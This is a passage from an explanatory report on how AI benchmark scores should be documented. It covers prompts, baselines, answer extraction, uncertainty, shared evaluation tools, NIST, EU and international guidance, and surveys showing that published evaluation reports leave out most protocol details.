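| Sampling and runs | Temperature 0; 1,121 correct, and 1,118 in a repeat run | The evaluator published one lucky run |
| Baselines | 84.2% without the suffix sentence; 41.0% with an order to answer immediately | The model does as well without the suffix, or without written steps |
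| Generation limit | 2,048 tokens; median output 210, 99th percentile 730; 4 outputs reached the limit | Unfinished outputs lowered the score |
| Extraction | The number after the last "Answer:"; 7 outputs had none and counted as wrong; a person found no errors in 200 random outputs | The program misread the answers |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval from 83.1% to 86.9%; results published for every question | The questions happened to suit the model |
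| Choice of prompt | Three wordings compared on 300 training problems before the test | The wording was the luckiest of many |

Some of these entries quantify the remaining uncertainty. Even if all seven unreadable answers were right, the score would rise only to 85.5%. Finding no errors in 200 random outputs means that the program's error rate is probably below about 1.5%, though not necessarily zero.

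If the evaluator reports both baselines, a reader can see that written reasoning raises Model X's score by 44 points, but that the suffix itself may add nothing. Suppose the published results show that the model got 58 questions right only with the suffix and 48 only without it. The suffix effect is then ten questions, or 0.8 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 2.3 points.

The record also helps readers compare scores. If another company reports 88% for Model Y with eight worked examples, they can see that the prompts differed, and anyone with access to Model Y can rerun it with Model X's prompt.

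Even this record doesn't rule out the explanation that Model X was trained on the test questions, because GSM8K has been public since 2021. Checking that requires new questions or information about the training data.

### What shared tools fix

Evaluators can start from tools or standards that several organisations publish. These fix parts of the protocol in advance, but they handle step-by-step instructions very differently.

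| Tool | What it fixes | Step-by-step instruction |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's evaluation harness | A file for each task sets the prompt, examples, stop sequences and extraction rule | Only in some versions of a task |
| HELM, from Stanford | The same prompt format and examples for every model, with prompts and outputs published | Not a general one; the 2022 version used worked examples on some mathematics tests |
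| OLMES, from the Allen Institute for AI | Five chosen examples and exact scoring rules for ten multiple-choice tests | None in the original 2024 standard, which compares the probabilities of answers |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Short zero-shot prompts and the code that scores the answers | Yes, in its mathematics and multiple-choice prompts |

Naming the benchmark and the tool isn't enough to identify the protocol behind a score. EleutherAI's harness has a GSM8K task with five solved examples, another with eight, and a zero-shot version that starts the answer with "Let's think step by step". The standard task reports two scores for the same outputs, one using a strict rule for extracting the answer and one using a flexible rule. Users can also change the number of examples or add a chat template.

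To measure the suffix's effect with simple-evals, an evaluator has to remove the instruction from the prompt and run the test again. Evaluation tools also can't control the software behind a commercial API, so the evaluator has to report the model version and date.

### Official and proposed standards

The main US document is NIST AI 800-2, from the government's standards agency. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as preliminary guidance for voluntary use. The agency published a draft on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March. The International Network was still citing that draft in July.

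According to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response by researchers at Princeton, the NIST draft says evaluators should document their protocol settings and consider reporting results for each question as well as averages. The response also says the draft discusses sensitivity to prompts and treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the draft also recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against claims that go beyond what a benchmark tests.

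The Princeton researchers support most of this, but they want several runs to be a basic requirement, whereas the draft presents the number of runs as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They argue that two systems can both score 70% but fail in different ways, which a single run can't show. One may fail on the same 30% of tasks every time, so users can learn to avoid those tasks, while the other may fail on different tasks each time, which makes it much harder to rely on.

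The International Network's guidance is more detailed on questions about the suffix. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents it as the network's first document of this kind. The guidance, which is also voluntary, recommends that evaluators report reasoning effort alongside results, justify their sampling settings, and keep full logs with the model version, provider, prompt templates and exact version of the evaluation code. It warns that outputs can vary at temperature zero, so greedy decoding doesn't remove the need for repeat runs.

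The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the closest of these to a legal requirement. Companies choose whether to sign it, but following it is one way to show compliance with the AI Act, which legally requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes. A faulty extractor undermines internal validity, because the score no longer reflects the model's answers. A prompt unlike anything users would send undermines external validity. The appendix also commits signatories to eliciting a model's capabilities well enough to keep the risk of underestimating them low.

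STREAM, a standard researchers proposed in 2025, covers published reports on whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under the standard, a report should describe elicitation, as well as how the test works and what the results mean. It has no legal force.

An evaluator who publishes a GSM8K score without its prompt does not legally violate any of these standards. The binding duties concern safety evaluations of the most capable models, and the detailed documentation goes to regulators, so readers of a benchmark table may see none of it.

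### What evaluators report in practice

Published reports omit much of this list. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting, such as the temperature, the generation limit or the prompt template, was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported results, the outside evaluators filled in 16.6% of the fields and the developers 0.0%.

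These figures come from an automated system that draws on shared databases. It may miss settings reported only in a footnote or an appendix, though it would have to miss a great many to change the overall finding. Outside checks are also rare. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a result. Where several had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than Reuel and colleagues' 5% threshold about half the time.

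Academic papers have similar gaps. Pape and colleagues searched more than 35,000 papers from leading conferences and found 9,018 that ran open-weight models locally. Three-quarters linked to code or a project page. Of the 2,257 that didn't, only 36% named the inference engine. Of 6,098 linked GitHub repositories, 460 had been deleted, were empty or contained only documentation, and just 3,860 specified the software that the code needed.

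Researchers report prompts more often than model versions, at least in software engineering. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) examined 286 papers and found that 70% printed at least some of their prompts word for word, but only 16% gave the exact model version. A reader of many of these papers could unknowingly send the same prompt to a different model. Fewer than half of the papers mentioned refining prompts, and a reader can't tell whether the others involved no refinement or just didn't report it.

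Even a careful paper can omit information needed to rerun its evaluation. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) gives the paper behind SWE-bench, a well-known programming test, half marks for inference settings. The SWE-bench paper reports greedy decoding and one attempt per problem, but not the inference engine for its open-weight model or the evaluation date.

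### Objections to disclosure

Reporting these details should take little extra work. The program that runs a benchmark already has the prompt, settings, outputs and marks, and can save them automatically. Counting the unfinished outputs takes one more line of code. Earlier documentation schemes made evaluators fill in forms by hand. Reuel and colleagues report that evaluators have seldom adopted those schemes, partly because the forms repeated what was already in other documents.

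Other items require money or time. A baseline can double the computing bill, and someone has to read the outputs to check the extractor. The International Network acknowledges that it is an open question what evaluators with small budgets should do first. They could reasonably publish everything the program has already saved, then read a sample of outputs, and run a baseline only when the report makes a claim about the prompt.

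A more serious concern is that publishing test material can ruin a test. Later models may train on public questions and answers, so the network suggests keeping them private. For tests of dangerous abilities, the outputs may also be harmful. An evaluator can still report most of the list without releasing the questions. The evaluator can publish the prompt template with a placeholder for the question, give each question a random number, and list which ones the model got right, which is enough for a paired comparison.

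Checking the extractor requires the model's outputs. If the test is private, the evaluator can let an independent reviewer read the outputs and publish how many extraction errors the reviewer found. Any solved examples in the prompt should come from outside the private set, since printing the prompt would otherwise reveal private questions.

Companies also have trade secrets, such as a system prompt or a harness that took months to build. They can keep these private, but a score from a secret method supports a narrower claim. It shows that the company got 85% from its model, not that a customer could get the same score or that a rival's model would do worse with the same help. A company that wants to make those broader claims can also run a public protocol and report the two scores side by side.
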